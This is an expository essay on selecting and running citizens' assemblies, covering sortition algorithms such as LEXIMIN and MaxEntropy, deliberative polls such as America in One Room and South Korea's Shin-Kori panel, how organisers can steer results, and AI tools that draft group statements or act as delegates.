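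In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether quotas on some traits also make a panel's opinions representative. They drew 40-member panels from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents and compared each panel's concern about climate change with the pool's. Without quotas, an average of 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to different people for the panel to match the pool. Quotas on seven demographic traits left the figure at 3.8, and adding quotas for party support lowered it only to 3.6, even though party and climate concern were correlated. A quota on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

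The result is weaker evidence against demographic quotas than it looks. Panels drawn without quotas were compared with the same pool they came from, so quotas could correct only chance errors. An education quota should help more than it did here when the pool has too many graduates and graduates worry more about the climate. Still, the experiment shows that organisers cannot assume a panel balanced by age, region and party is also balanced on the issue.

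### A fair chance for each volunteer

Quotas make it almost impossible to give all volunteers the same chance of selection. Suppose 60 people in a pool of 300 have no degree, but 24 of the panel's 40 seats must go to people without one. Those 60 volunteers have, on average, a 40% chance of selection, while the 240 graduates compete for the other 16 seats and have a chance of about 7%.

Older selection software made the inequality much worse than it had to be. It filled seats one at a time, choosing randomly among people who seemed unlikely to cause trouble with the quotas later. This usually produced a valid panel, but nobody controlled how likely each volunteer was to be on it. Flanigan and colleagues instead start from the set of all panels that satisfy the quotas and give each panel *P* a probability λ(P). The chance that volunteer *i* serves is then

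πᵢ = Σ λ(P), summed over every valid panel P that includes i.

The LEXIMIN algorithm sets the probability of drawing each possible panel so that the lowest chance any individual has of being selected is as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and so on.

For example, a two-person panel might need one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The women who volunteer are Anna and Beth, who have degrees, and Carol, who does not. The men are David, who has a degree, and Ed and Frank, who do not. The valid panels are Carol with David and the four that pair Anna or Beth with Ed or Frank. If all five were equally likely, Carol and David would each have a 20% chance of being chosen and the others 40%. LEXIMIN gives the Carol–David panel a probability of one third and divides the rest so that all six people have a one-third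 chance.

Real pools have far too many valid panels to list. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few, finds the fairest probabilities for those, and adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most, until no addition helps. On ten real assemblies this took between one second and 67 minutes on a laptop. Results for five of them show how much the lowest chance rose:

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older software | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
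|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% or less | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

Across all ten, the volunteer least likely to be chosen under LEXIMIN had between 26% and 65% of the average chance, with a median of 49%. The older software typically gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

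The people the selection method neglected had several traits that were common in the pool, so they may have volunteered more often than average. Flanigan and colleagues show that this could not have made up for the neglect, because the least favoured volunteers were typically over 100 times less likely to be chosen than average. If 2% of people accept invitations, someone would have to accept more than 200% of the time to compensate.

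LEXIMIN is fair only to volunteers, however, and does not correct for the 95% or more of people who decline. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) described an earlier method that aimed to equalise chances of selection across the whole population, but it relied on assumptions that do not fit how organisers currently recruit.

### Lotteries after LEXIMIN

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) reports that Panelot, a free website that hosts LEXIMIN and related tools, was used to select 1,071 panels on 294 days in 2024 and 2025. That count probably includes trial runs, since it roughly matches estimates of how many mini-publics have ever been held. Researchers have found several weaknesses in LEXIMIN.

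Volunteers can lie to improve their chances of being chosen. The selection rule LEXIMIN raises low chances without limiting high ones, so a person who falsely claims a rare trait can become almost certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that the opposite rule, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, also fails because it leaves many people with no chance. Their rule, Goldilocks, tries to avoid both very high and very low chances.

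LEXIMIN also relies on a small number of panels. In the six-person example, it could equalise everyone's chances using only Anna with Ed, Beth with Frank, and Carol with David, so Anna could never serve with Frank. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes making every valid panel equally likely. Its method, MaxEntropy, is easy to explain as drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel fails. Actually redrawing until a panel passes would take far too long, but the paper's algorithm gets the same result faster and worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries.

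MaxEntropy's panels contained more varied combinations of traits and did better on traits without quotas. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one quota and checked whether panels still met it, LEXIMIN often had no chance of doing so, because none of the few panels it used would have passed. But MaxEntropy was less fair to individuals. Over 47 lotteries, the lowest chance any person had of being selected averaged 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A combined version keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances but spreads them over as many panels as possible, which recovers most of the variety. However, it is slow and finished on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

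One advantage of a short list of panels is that the public can check it. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers published 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning panel's three digits live with lottery machines. Volunteers could see how many of the panels included them. MaxEntropy needs a much longer list to represent everyone's chances accurately.

Other work covers the steps before and after the draw. Municipalities hold Germany's population registers, so organisers have to decide which towns to contact and how many letters to send each one. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers ways to do this without sending a large town fewer letters than a small one. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) estimate which members are likely to drop out and choose replacements who would restore the balance.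 *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) also aims to keep volunteers' chances of selection nearly equal. For permanent bodies, *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) develops lotteries that give everyone the same chance of selection over a series of panels and aim to make both each panel and the series as a whole representative.

### How far a panel's choice can be from the public's

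A representative panel is useful to outsiders only if it makes decisions that suit them. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, measure this with a quantity called metric distortion. They place every person and every policy option on an imaginary map, where the distance between a person and an option represents how badly the option would suit that person. As on a real map, distances are the same in both directions and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance from its own members.

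Distortion compares the cost of that choice with the cost of the best option for everyone:

distortion = expected total cost to the public of the panel's choice ÷ total cost to the public of its best option,

taken for the least favourable map. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. For a panel drawn uniformly at random from the whole population, distortion is at most 1 + ε if the number of members is at least the larger of

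(25 / 2ε²) × ln(144m / ε) and 3 + 3 log₂(72m / ε),

rounded up to a multiple of three. Here *m* is the number of options and ε, between 0 and 1, is the extra cost one is willing to accept.

The formula does not include population size, so South Korea needs no larger a panel than Ulsan does. Panel size depends far more on the desired accuracy than on the number of options. With two options, 72 members are enough to keep the expected cost to at most double the minimum, 318 to keep it within 50% of the minimum, and 9,957 to keep it within 10%. With ten options, the figures rise to 93, 399 and 11,970.

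These sizes give a guarantee even in the worst case, but smaller panels usually do much better than their worst case. In the example of the public that is 55% in favour, suppose that everyone who loses is harmed equally and no one who wins is harmed. The panel of 101 gets the majority wrong about 16% of the time, but rejecting the proposal does only 22% more harm than accepting it, because nearly as many people wanted it rejected. On average, the panel's decisions therefore do about 3.5% more harm than always following the majority would. Under these assumptions, a random panel is most likely to err when the public is closely divided, which is also when an error does the least additional harm.

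A uniform lottery can do well on average but still, with tiny probability, seat only extremists. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a different lottery, Fair Greedy Capture, limits this risk. It draws growing circles around everyone on the map until one circle contains a panel seat's worth of people, such as 1% of the population for a panel of 100. It picks one person in that circle at random, sets the others in the circle aside and repeats. Everyone still has an equal chance of being chosen, and with three or more seats, no possible panel can choose an option whose total distance from the population is more than 127 times the minimum. That limit is very loose, but a uniform lottery has no fixed limit.

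An equal chance of selection guarantees much less on its own. If a coin toss decides whether to seat everyone from the left half of the map or everyone from the right half, each person has the same chance of being seated, but the expected cost can nearly double.

The theorem's biggest gap for real assemblies is that it assumes nobody refuses to take part. If 5% of people accept, it describes how well the panel serves people like the volunteers. It also treats opinions as fixed. The distances can instead represent the opinions people would hold after deliberating, but then the guarantee is about what the public would want if it deliberated too, and Lafont denies that such a hypothetical opinion gives a panel the right to decide. Finally, the model adds up the burdens on everyone, so a decision could score well even if nearly all the burden fell on the people living beside a reactor.

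### What a panel should represent

Organisers usually set quotas for demographic traits, because official statistics show what the population looks like and traits such as age are easy to check. The public seems to care more about opinions. Kalayci and colleagues asked Britons which of two invented candidates for a citizens' assembly would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party mattered most. For a climate assembly, party and climate concern both mattered more than any demographic trait.

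Demographics still mattered, especially for some groups. Respondents aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from a different age group for the general assembly. Women were 12 points less likely to choose a candidate of a different gender, and men were 5 points less likely. The survey asked about individual candidates, but people may want different things from a whole panel. One respondent thought ethnicity, gender and disability were irrelevant to who represented them personally, but still wanted members from those groups to be present.

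The Swiss assembly used political orientation when choosing its members, and DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, says they can use quotas on attitudes in some contexts. Such quotas are the most direct remedy when supporters of a proposal volunteer more readily than opponents. But people can lie about their opinions more easily than about their age, and organisers need reliable figures on public opinion to set the quotas. They also have to decide which opinions to balance. A quota for and against nuclear power, for example, would not ensure a balance of views on whether to trust the regulator.

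Germann notes that many scholars of deliberation think a panel needs every starting viewpoint, but not in exact proportion, because its purpose is to hear the arguments. This is reasonable if the panel produces a list of considerations for others to weigh. But if it settles an issue by 52% to 48%, the proportions can decide the result. Outsiders who learn that a panel was skewed also see its decision as less legitimate.

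Allocating seats in proportion to population gives little weight to people with an unusually large stake, such as the residents around Shin-Kori. A group of 50,000 would on average get less than half a seat on a 471-member panel, and would get no seat in about 63% of random draws. Giving residents extra seats would reflect their larger stake but end the equal chance of selection that makes the lottery attractive. Organisers can instead invite them as witnesses, which guarantees that they are heard without giving them a vote.

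Small minorities face the same problem on every issue. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no members on a random panel of 100. A quota can guarantee one member, but if the panel talks in groups of eight, that person sits at only one of about twelve tables. One person also cannot show the range of opinion within a minority.

Quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee enough young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* points out. Organisers soon cannot set a quota for every combination of traits, because two sexes, four age groups, eight regions, three levels of education and four political camps make 768 combinations, far more than there are seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) proposes lotteries that give any large enough group of similar people its share of the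 seats, without organisers having to name the groups in advance. A group whose share is less than one seat still has no guaranteed place unless organisers deliberately overrepresent it.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin sees the exclusion of most people as part of a wider conflict among three democratic aims: political equality, deliberation and mass participation. He argues that pursuing any two with familiar institutions tends to defeat the third.

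Elections and referendums combine equality with mass participation, since everyone may vote and each vote counts the same. But one vote among millions rarely changes the result, so voters have little reason to study the issues, and deliberation suffers. Open public meetings combine participation with deliberation, but they are unequal because the people who attend differ from those who stay home. A randomly chosen panel combines equality with deliberation but leaves nearly everyone out. To combine all three, Fishkin proposes Deliberation Day, when nearly everyone would deliberate.

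Only 3% to 8% of people invited to join a panel accept, so its members are partly self-selected, like those at an open meeting, though random invitations and quotas reduce this problem. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would remove much of the remaining self-selection, but it would force people to spend several weekends deliberating, which most of those invited now choose not to do.

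## How discussion changes opinions, and who can steer it

A panel chosen by lottery can start with the same mix of opinions as the public, but separate evidence is needed to show that discussion leads the panel to the opinions the public would hold after deliberating. Researchers cannot observe a whole country deliberating, so they have to test this indirectly, by measuring how discussion changes a sample's opinions and asking whether another sample or organiser would have produced the same result.

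### How a deliberative poll works

The deliberative poll is the method best suited to this, because it records opinions before and after. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, set out the procedure:

1. Pollsters give a random sample a standard questionnaire before its members see any material.
2. Organisers write a briefing with the arguments for and against each option. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks it for balance and accuracy.
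3. The sample meets, usually for a long weekend, and organisers assign people at random to small groups. Trained moderators try to get the arguments on both sides discussed without revealing their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to competing experts in a session that everyone attends.
5. Members answer the original questionnaire again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires but gets no briefing and has no organised discussion.

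The control group is there because opinions also change for other reasons, such as a big news story. Researchers subtract its change from the participants' change:

effect of deliberating = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before).

This shows whether the weekend as a whole changed people's minds, but not which part of it did. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls that separated the parts, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

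Members also never vote by a show of hands. That protects them from pressure to conform, which is harder to avoid in a citizens' assembly that has to produce joint recommendations.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. All but three finished it. A control group of 844 did not attend. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

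Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of each party had started at opposite ends of the scale, with a majority of those who took a side leaning the same way as their party's extreme. The average ratings for six of them show how uneven the changes were:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
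| Accept fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.1 | 3.7 → 4.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 |

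*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer on 20 of 26 proposals after discussion. Republican support for accepting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the control group's opinions barely changed. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The parties came no closer on the Green New Deal or on oil and gas.

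The 2024 study also followed both groups for more than a year. The researchers combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. By July 2020, ten months after Dallas, participants' scores had moved most of the way back, and the remaining difference seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. But the two groups' voting intentions differed just before the 2020 election, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attributed this to participants having become more engaged in politics.

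Fishkin and colleagues argue that it does not matter for public consultation if changes in opinion fade, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if the government only wants advice that week, but less reassuring if the conclusion will bind people for decades. Ten months after going to Dallas, participants held, on average, roughly the policy views they would have held if they had never gone. They may have forgotten good arguments or heard better ones since, and surveys of their opinions cannot show which.

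### What changed in the Shin-Kori panel

Participants in the South Korean poll on the Shin-Kori reactors had much longer to prepare. The process lasted 33 days in the autumn of 2017, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. The commission surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 from the 5,981 who were willing to take part, balancing them by sex, age and initial view on the reactors. Of these, 478 came to an orientation meeting. They received a 70-page sourcebook and eleven video lectures, and could put questions to experts on both sides.

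In October, 471 of them met for three days in Cheonan. They covered the general arguments, safety and the environment, the economics, and finally their overall judgement. In each session the two sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and each group asked each side one question. The side had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to rebut, and it then had one more minute to respond.

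The commission surveyed the panel four times, and three of the surveys show how the balance of opinion changed. Before the panellists received any information, 57.0% of those who took a side wanted to finish the reactors. The figure was 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the three-day forum. Jang and colleagues present these figures as the benchmark that their simulated panel failed to match.

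Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided panellists before the forum and about 13 afterwards. Most of those who made up their minds chose to finish the reactors. But since the overall balance of opinion stayed the same, they must have divided in much the same way as everyone else, unless people switching sides offset the difference. Outsiders cannot check this because the commission did not release individual records from the later surveys.

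The commission's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, said members had become "increasingly convinced" that construction should resume, and World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported rising support in every age group, with the largest rise among people in their twenties and thirties. Support did rise as a share of the whole panel, but mainly because far fewer people were undecided. Discussion helped people commit to a side but hardly changed which side was ahead. Lafont's objection that deliberation makes a panel unlike its public therefore has less force here than in Japan's pension poll, where support collapsed.

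The final survey also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53.2% of panellists wanted South Korea to rely on it less, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. They rated safety the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, infers that panellists wanted to move away from nuclear power but thought the country could not switch to other sources immediately.

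The government followed both parts of the recommendation, but Moon's promise of no further reactors was easier to undo than the construction. In January 2026 South Korea decided to go ahead with new reactors. Financial News (2026), a Korean newspaper, reports that people are interpreting the decision as the end of Moon's phase-out. The ministry in charge had held two policy debates and commissioned ordinary opinion surveys, in which more than 60% supported the new projects.

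### Would a second panel have agreed?

South Korea convened only one panel on Shin-Kori, and America in One Room had only one group of deliberators, so neither directly shows whether a repeat would give the same result. But if the 471 Shin-Kori panellists were a simple random sample and made up their minds independently, a second panel that went through the same process would also have favoured finishing the reactors more than 99% of the time.

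But panellists do not make up their minds independently. They all heard the same speakers, and a brilliant or clumsy presentation could have moved hundreds of them at once. Suppose such accidents typically push a panel's result five percentage points one way or the other. Chance in the draw adds about 2.3 points. Both affect the first panel as well as the second, so the typical difference between two panels would be

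√(2 × 2.3² + 2 × 5²) ≈ 7.8 percentage points.

The Korean majority was 59.5%, so a second panel would then agree with it about 89% of the time. If the first panel had split 52 to 48, the second would agree only about 60% of the time. The five-point figure is invented, and organisers would have to run several panels on the same question to find the real one.

Texas came fairly close to doing this. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies held deliberative polls of their own customers about how to meet future demand. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) report in *Listening to Customers* that the share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%, averaged over the eight polls. The change is therefore unlikely to have come from one unusual poll. But the eight samples came from different groups of customers, and an average hides how much the panels differed. Even agreement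 among the panels wouldn't rule out a shared bias, because if all eight briefings had been too favorable to wind farms, all eight panels would probably have leaned the same way.

Comparisons between countries are less informative. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, compares the Korean poll with one that Japan's government held on nuclear power in 2012. Deliberation increased support for abolishing nuclear power in Japan, while in Korea it increased support both for finishing the reactors and for an eventual phase-out. The Fukushima disaster had happened only a year before the Japanese poll, which asked about energy goals for 2030, so the two panels could reasonably have reached different conclusions.

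A better test would give the same question to several random samples from the same public, each prepared by a different rival organiser. If the results differed by no more than chance allows, outsiders would have good evidence that the conclusion came from people like them. If the results depended on the organiser, outsiders would know that it didn't. Without such a test, the Shin-Kori result is good evidence of what South Koreans would have concluded from the same briefing and speakers, but weaker evidence of what they would have concluded from different ones.

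### Where organisers can steer the result

The convenor can first steer the outcome by choosing the question. The Korean commission asked about two part-built reactors, on which, as Jung reported, the builders had already spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Asking about them before any money had been spent would have been a different question. When the commission asked the same panellists about nuclear power in general, most wanted less of it. A government that wanted more reactors would have had good reason to ask only about the two part-built ones, and a government that wanted fewer would have had good reason to ask only about nuclear power in general. The commission reduced this problem by asking both questions, though Isozaki notes that Japanese newspapers still presented the result as a rejection of the phase-out.

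Critics also complained that Moon had pressured the panel by stopping construction before it met. If so, the pressure did not work, since the panel voted to resume construction.

Participants in America in One Room moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics. An organiser could therefore have reported an overall shift in either direction from the same participants by choosing which topics they discussed. The actual organisers took most of the topics from a survey of what the public wanted to hear debated in the presidential campaign and used proposals from candidates and other policymakers on both sides.

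#### The briefing

The Korean sourcebook had four chapters. The commission wrote the first two, on the process and on the background to nuclear power, and each side wrote one making its own case. Half the copies, chosen at random, printed the two sides' chapters in the opposite order. A panel of nuclear energy experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments.

Both sides objected to how the book was compiled. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which supported construction, complained on the day of publication that its opponents had accepted only two of its 19 objections to their chapter and had added notes about five more. It said the panel was given the other 12 errors as facts. This is one side's account, and that side won the vote, so the alleged errors did not decide the result. Still, the complaint shows the weakness of letting each side write its own chapter. Panellists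 get the strongest case from each side, but they have to work out for themselves which claims are true.

Alternatively, the organisers can write everything, which gives them more power. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that, for a later America in One Room poll, Stanford scholars prepared the background material and Norman Bradburn, a specialist in survey questions, used it to draft the questionnaire. Bradburn is also a co-author of both studies of the 2019 event. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views is a sensible check here, though its value depends on who appoints them.

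#### The experts and the order of speakers

Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, think the last speech the Korean panel heard influenced its answers to the final survey. The survey let panellists suggest in their own words what the government should do next. Local residents, companies and land came up 189 times, more than any subject except nuclear power and renewables. Yet the official materials had hardly mentioned compensation or relocation for residents, apart from about five seconds in one video. The closing presentation against the reactors, given just before the survey, had described residents near another plant who were demanding to be moved. Kim and Yim conclude that panellists gave too much weight to whatever they had heard most recently.

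Their own figures suggest another explanation for much of this. The speech was about the harm that working reactors do to their neighbours, but 71 of the 90 mentions of compensating residents came in answers about what to do if construction stopped. Many of those panellists may have been thinking of people who had expected jobs and payments from the project. The 39 calls for measures to keep residents safe if construction went ahead fit the speech better. The side that gave the speech also lost the vote, so the speech had at most a limited effect on the main decision. Organisers could easily test for such effects by reversing the order of speakers for half the panel, as the commission did with the chapters of its book.

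Who is allowed to speak also matters. After the vote, the Korean Nuclear Society thanked the panellists for their judgement but complained about limits on which experts could take part.

#### The moderators and the timetable

Moderators can steer a group by hinting at their own views or by deciding who speaks next. At America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that open persuasion was rare, but people are less likely to notice a moderator who gives one argument plenty of time and cuts another short.

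The Korean commission told moderators to let groups run themselves. Panellists complained most about the lack of time. An hour shared among nine or ten people gives each six or seven minutes, and groups spent much of the hour agreeing on questions for the experts. Panellists therefore got more practice at questioning experts than at answering each other, which may help explain why so few switched sides.

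#### The options

Whoever drafts a survey's options decides which answers a panel can choose from. The Korean survey offered eight options for what should follow the decision, seven about nuclear power and one about renewable energy. None dealt with local residents, who then came up often in the written answers. The free-text box was a useful safeguard because it revealed this omission, but the headline figures came from the printed questions.

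South Korea's process also had outside checks. An institute at Seoul National University oversaw the commission's work, and a separate verification committee reviewed everything from the survey design to the discussions. The commission published its minutes. Joo, Lee and Park (2019), in *A Study on the Development of Public Deliberation Committees*, welcome the verification committee but criticise the commission for not planning which records to keep. They suggest recording everything members say, including in the small groups. Outsiders could then check who dominated a discussion, though some members might speak less freely.

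### Confident speakers and groups that go to extremes

Even a neutral organiser cannot stop panellists from influencing one another for bad reasons. Some people talk more, and others defer to them. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put people in groups of five and varied the number of women and the voting rule. When groups decided by majority and contained few women, the women spoke for much less than their share of the time and had less influence. The gap disappeared when women were in a large majority, or when there were few women but the group had to be unanimous. Men can therefore still speak more on a panel with equal numbers of men and women, depending on how organisers assign people to tables and which voting rule they choose.

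The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns of a different problem, that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. People hear more arguments for the popular side because more members can think of them. They also want to fit in, so they adjust their views towards what the others seem to admire. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a test of this in Colorado with separate groups of liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

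Those groups were like-minded by design and had little of the structure of a deliberative poll. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) gave Finnish groups discussion rules and trained moderators, and even like-minded opponents of immigration became more accepting of it. Countries and topics differed, so the comparison does not prove that the rules made the difference, but the Finnish result does show that discussion among people who agree need not make them more extreme.

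The broadest evidence on mixed groups comes from *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022), which examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. It tested whether groups became more uniform, moved towards the nearer extreme, or moved towards the initial views of their more privileged members. None of these shifts was routine or strong. Fishkin, who co-wrote the study, has an interest in the result, but the study covers far more groups than the laboratory experiments do. Comparing the groups would not, however, reveal the influence of a persuasive expert who moved every group in the hall in the same direction.

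### When software drafts the group's statement

A deliberative poll counts private answers, so nobody has to write a joint conclusion. An assembly that wants a shared text needs somebody to draft it, and the drafter can slant the meaning or leave out a minority's views. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system from Google DeepMind that does this drafting. It is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas.

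The system worked with small groups, usually of five people, who wrote to the machine instead of talking to each other. Each person first wrote a few sentences on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. One language model used these opinions to draft many group statements. A second model used what each person had written to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system then held a simulated election with the predicted rankings and showed the group the winners.

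People ranked the statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the leading one. The machine used the criticisms to draft new versions, ran another simulated election, and returned the best revisions for a final vote.

The simulated election does not protect minorities by itself. If the machine predicts that three of five people will rank a one-sided statement first, that statement beats every alternative, including a compromise that all five could accept. Only the drafts and the round of criticism can protect the other two. In the experiments, the revised statements incorporated dissenters' objections while keeping to the majority's position.

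The whole project had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process. An online assembly with a representative sample of British people produced similar results. However, the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the experiments do not show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator. The machine also did not check facts or keep the discussion on topic.

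That system ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Current models write far better, but better writing does not guarantee that a statement is faithful to what people said, and it may make an unfaithful one harder to spot. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how AI summaries of public comments can make people sound more united than they were and omit views that few people hold. When comments come in several languages, the summary often adopts the majority's framing of the issue. No established international standard yet exists for certifying such tools.

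These errors are more serious when more people take part, because they are harder to detect. Five people can read a summary of their opinions and see at once whether it misrepresents them, but nobody can check a summary against comments from 15,000 people. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the software classified their contributions and letting them object. Weinberg also proposes testing whether a tool preserves dissenting views as well as human summarisers do before any public body uses it.

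In the 2024 experiments, participants ranked and criticised the machine's drafts summarising their views, then voted at the end. This gave them a check on the wording, but the researchers had already chosen the question. On Low and colleagues' Habermolt (2026), AI agents contribute the opinions, so users need not read the draft.

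## AI agents that speak for people who instructed them

An AI delegate speaks for someone who has been asked for her views. An opponent of the Shin-Kori reactors could have told her own agent what she thought and sent it to argue, instead of having to hope that 471 strangers shared her values. Whether this would have given her a reason to accept the result would depend on whether the agent said what she would have said and got as good a hearing as other people's agents.

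### From an interview to a joint statement

AI tools can differ in how much of a decision they take over. In the bargaining game of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an advisor recommended a move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto it. Agents on Habermolt, the public website built by Low and colleagues, usually act without asking their users first, but users can later change what the agents wrote. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates, in which agents had posted 2,404 opinions.

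After interviewing its user, an agent looks for new debates as often as the user has chosen. If its stored memory of the user seems sufficient for a debate, it joins and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. Users can also send an agent to a particular debate, and it first interviews them about that topic.

Agents can read one another's opinions, and any of them may propose a joint statement. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements, and the site picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement wins if most agents prefer it to each of its rivals. Sometimes no statement does this, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then uses chains of victories linking one statement to another, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong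 as the rival's strongest chain back.

Debates stay open, so new statements can arrive after agents have ranked the old ones. The site inserts a late statement in the middle of each existing ranking, and agents can move it later. This starting position favors the leading statement, although Low and colleagues call it unbiased. Most agents will usually have ranked the leader in the top half, so it beats any newcomer until they rank again.

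The winning statements also tend to be vague. Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a statement, and had two AI judges rate the results on ten debates. The site's statements represented the agents' opinions best, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical detail. A score of 2 meant a general direction without specifics. A government that adopted such a statement would still have to decide most of the details, and the agents' users would have had no say in those.

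### What a faithful delegate would be

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a formal standard for a good delegate. They think requiring a delegate to say exactly what its person would say is too strict, because many differences in wording don't affect the outcome. They also think that comparing single remarks can miss how small errors may build up over several rounds.

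They compare outcomes instead. Imagine that a group goes through the same procedure twice, once in person and once with delegates replacing some or all of its members. The measure of how badly the delegates do is

D = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)]),

taken over all the procedures and ways of scoring under consideration. Here ω is the outcome the people reach themselves and ω′ the outcome with delegates. Q gives each participant's score for an outcome, E is the average over repeated runs, and L measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. A perfect delegate has a D of zero, which means it leads the group to the outcome its person would have led it to, or to one that everybody would score the same.

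Jarrett and colleagues trained models to criticise draft statements in people's place and tested them on records from 2,290 British participants in the research behind the Habermas Machine. When models without the extra training wrote the criticisms, people's predicted agreement with the final statement clearly fell. With the trained models, it fell little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone's criticisms. One participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

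Another model predicted the agreement scores, so no human participant confirmed that the new statements were as good. A useless delegate can also meet the standard if the person it represents would have had little effect on the outcome. When models replaced only one person's criticism, an AI judge found the final statements about equally close to the original whichever model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediating software tended to ignore unusual criticisms. Predicted agreement still fell when the model writing the replacement had no extra training. The standard is acceptable for simulating a procedure before using it on real people, which is what Jarrett and colleagues intend. They do not recommend delegates as substitutes for human accountability. The standard is not enough for a dissenter who wants her objection on record, because a delegate can meet it without stating that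 objection.

### How well agents know their users

Models can learn individual preferences that party loyalty does not reveal. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports that models trained on these choices predicted choices outside the training data better than a rule that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side.

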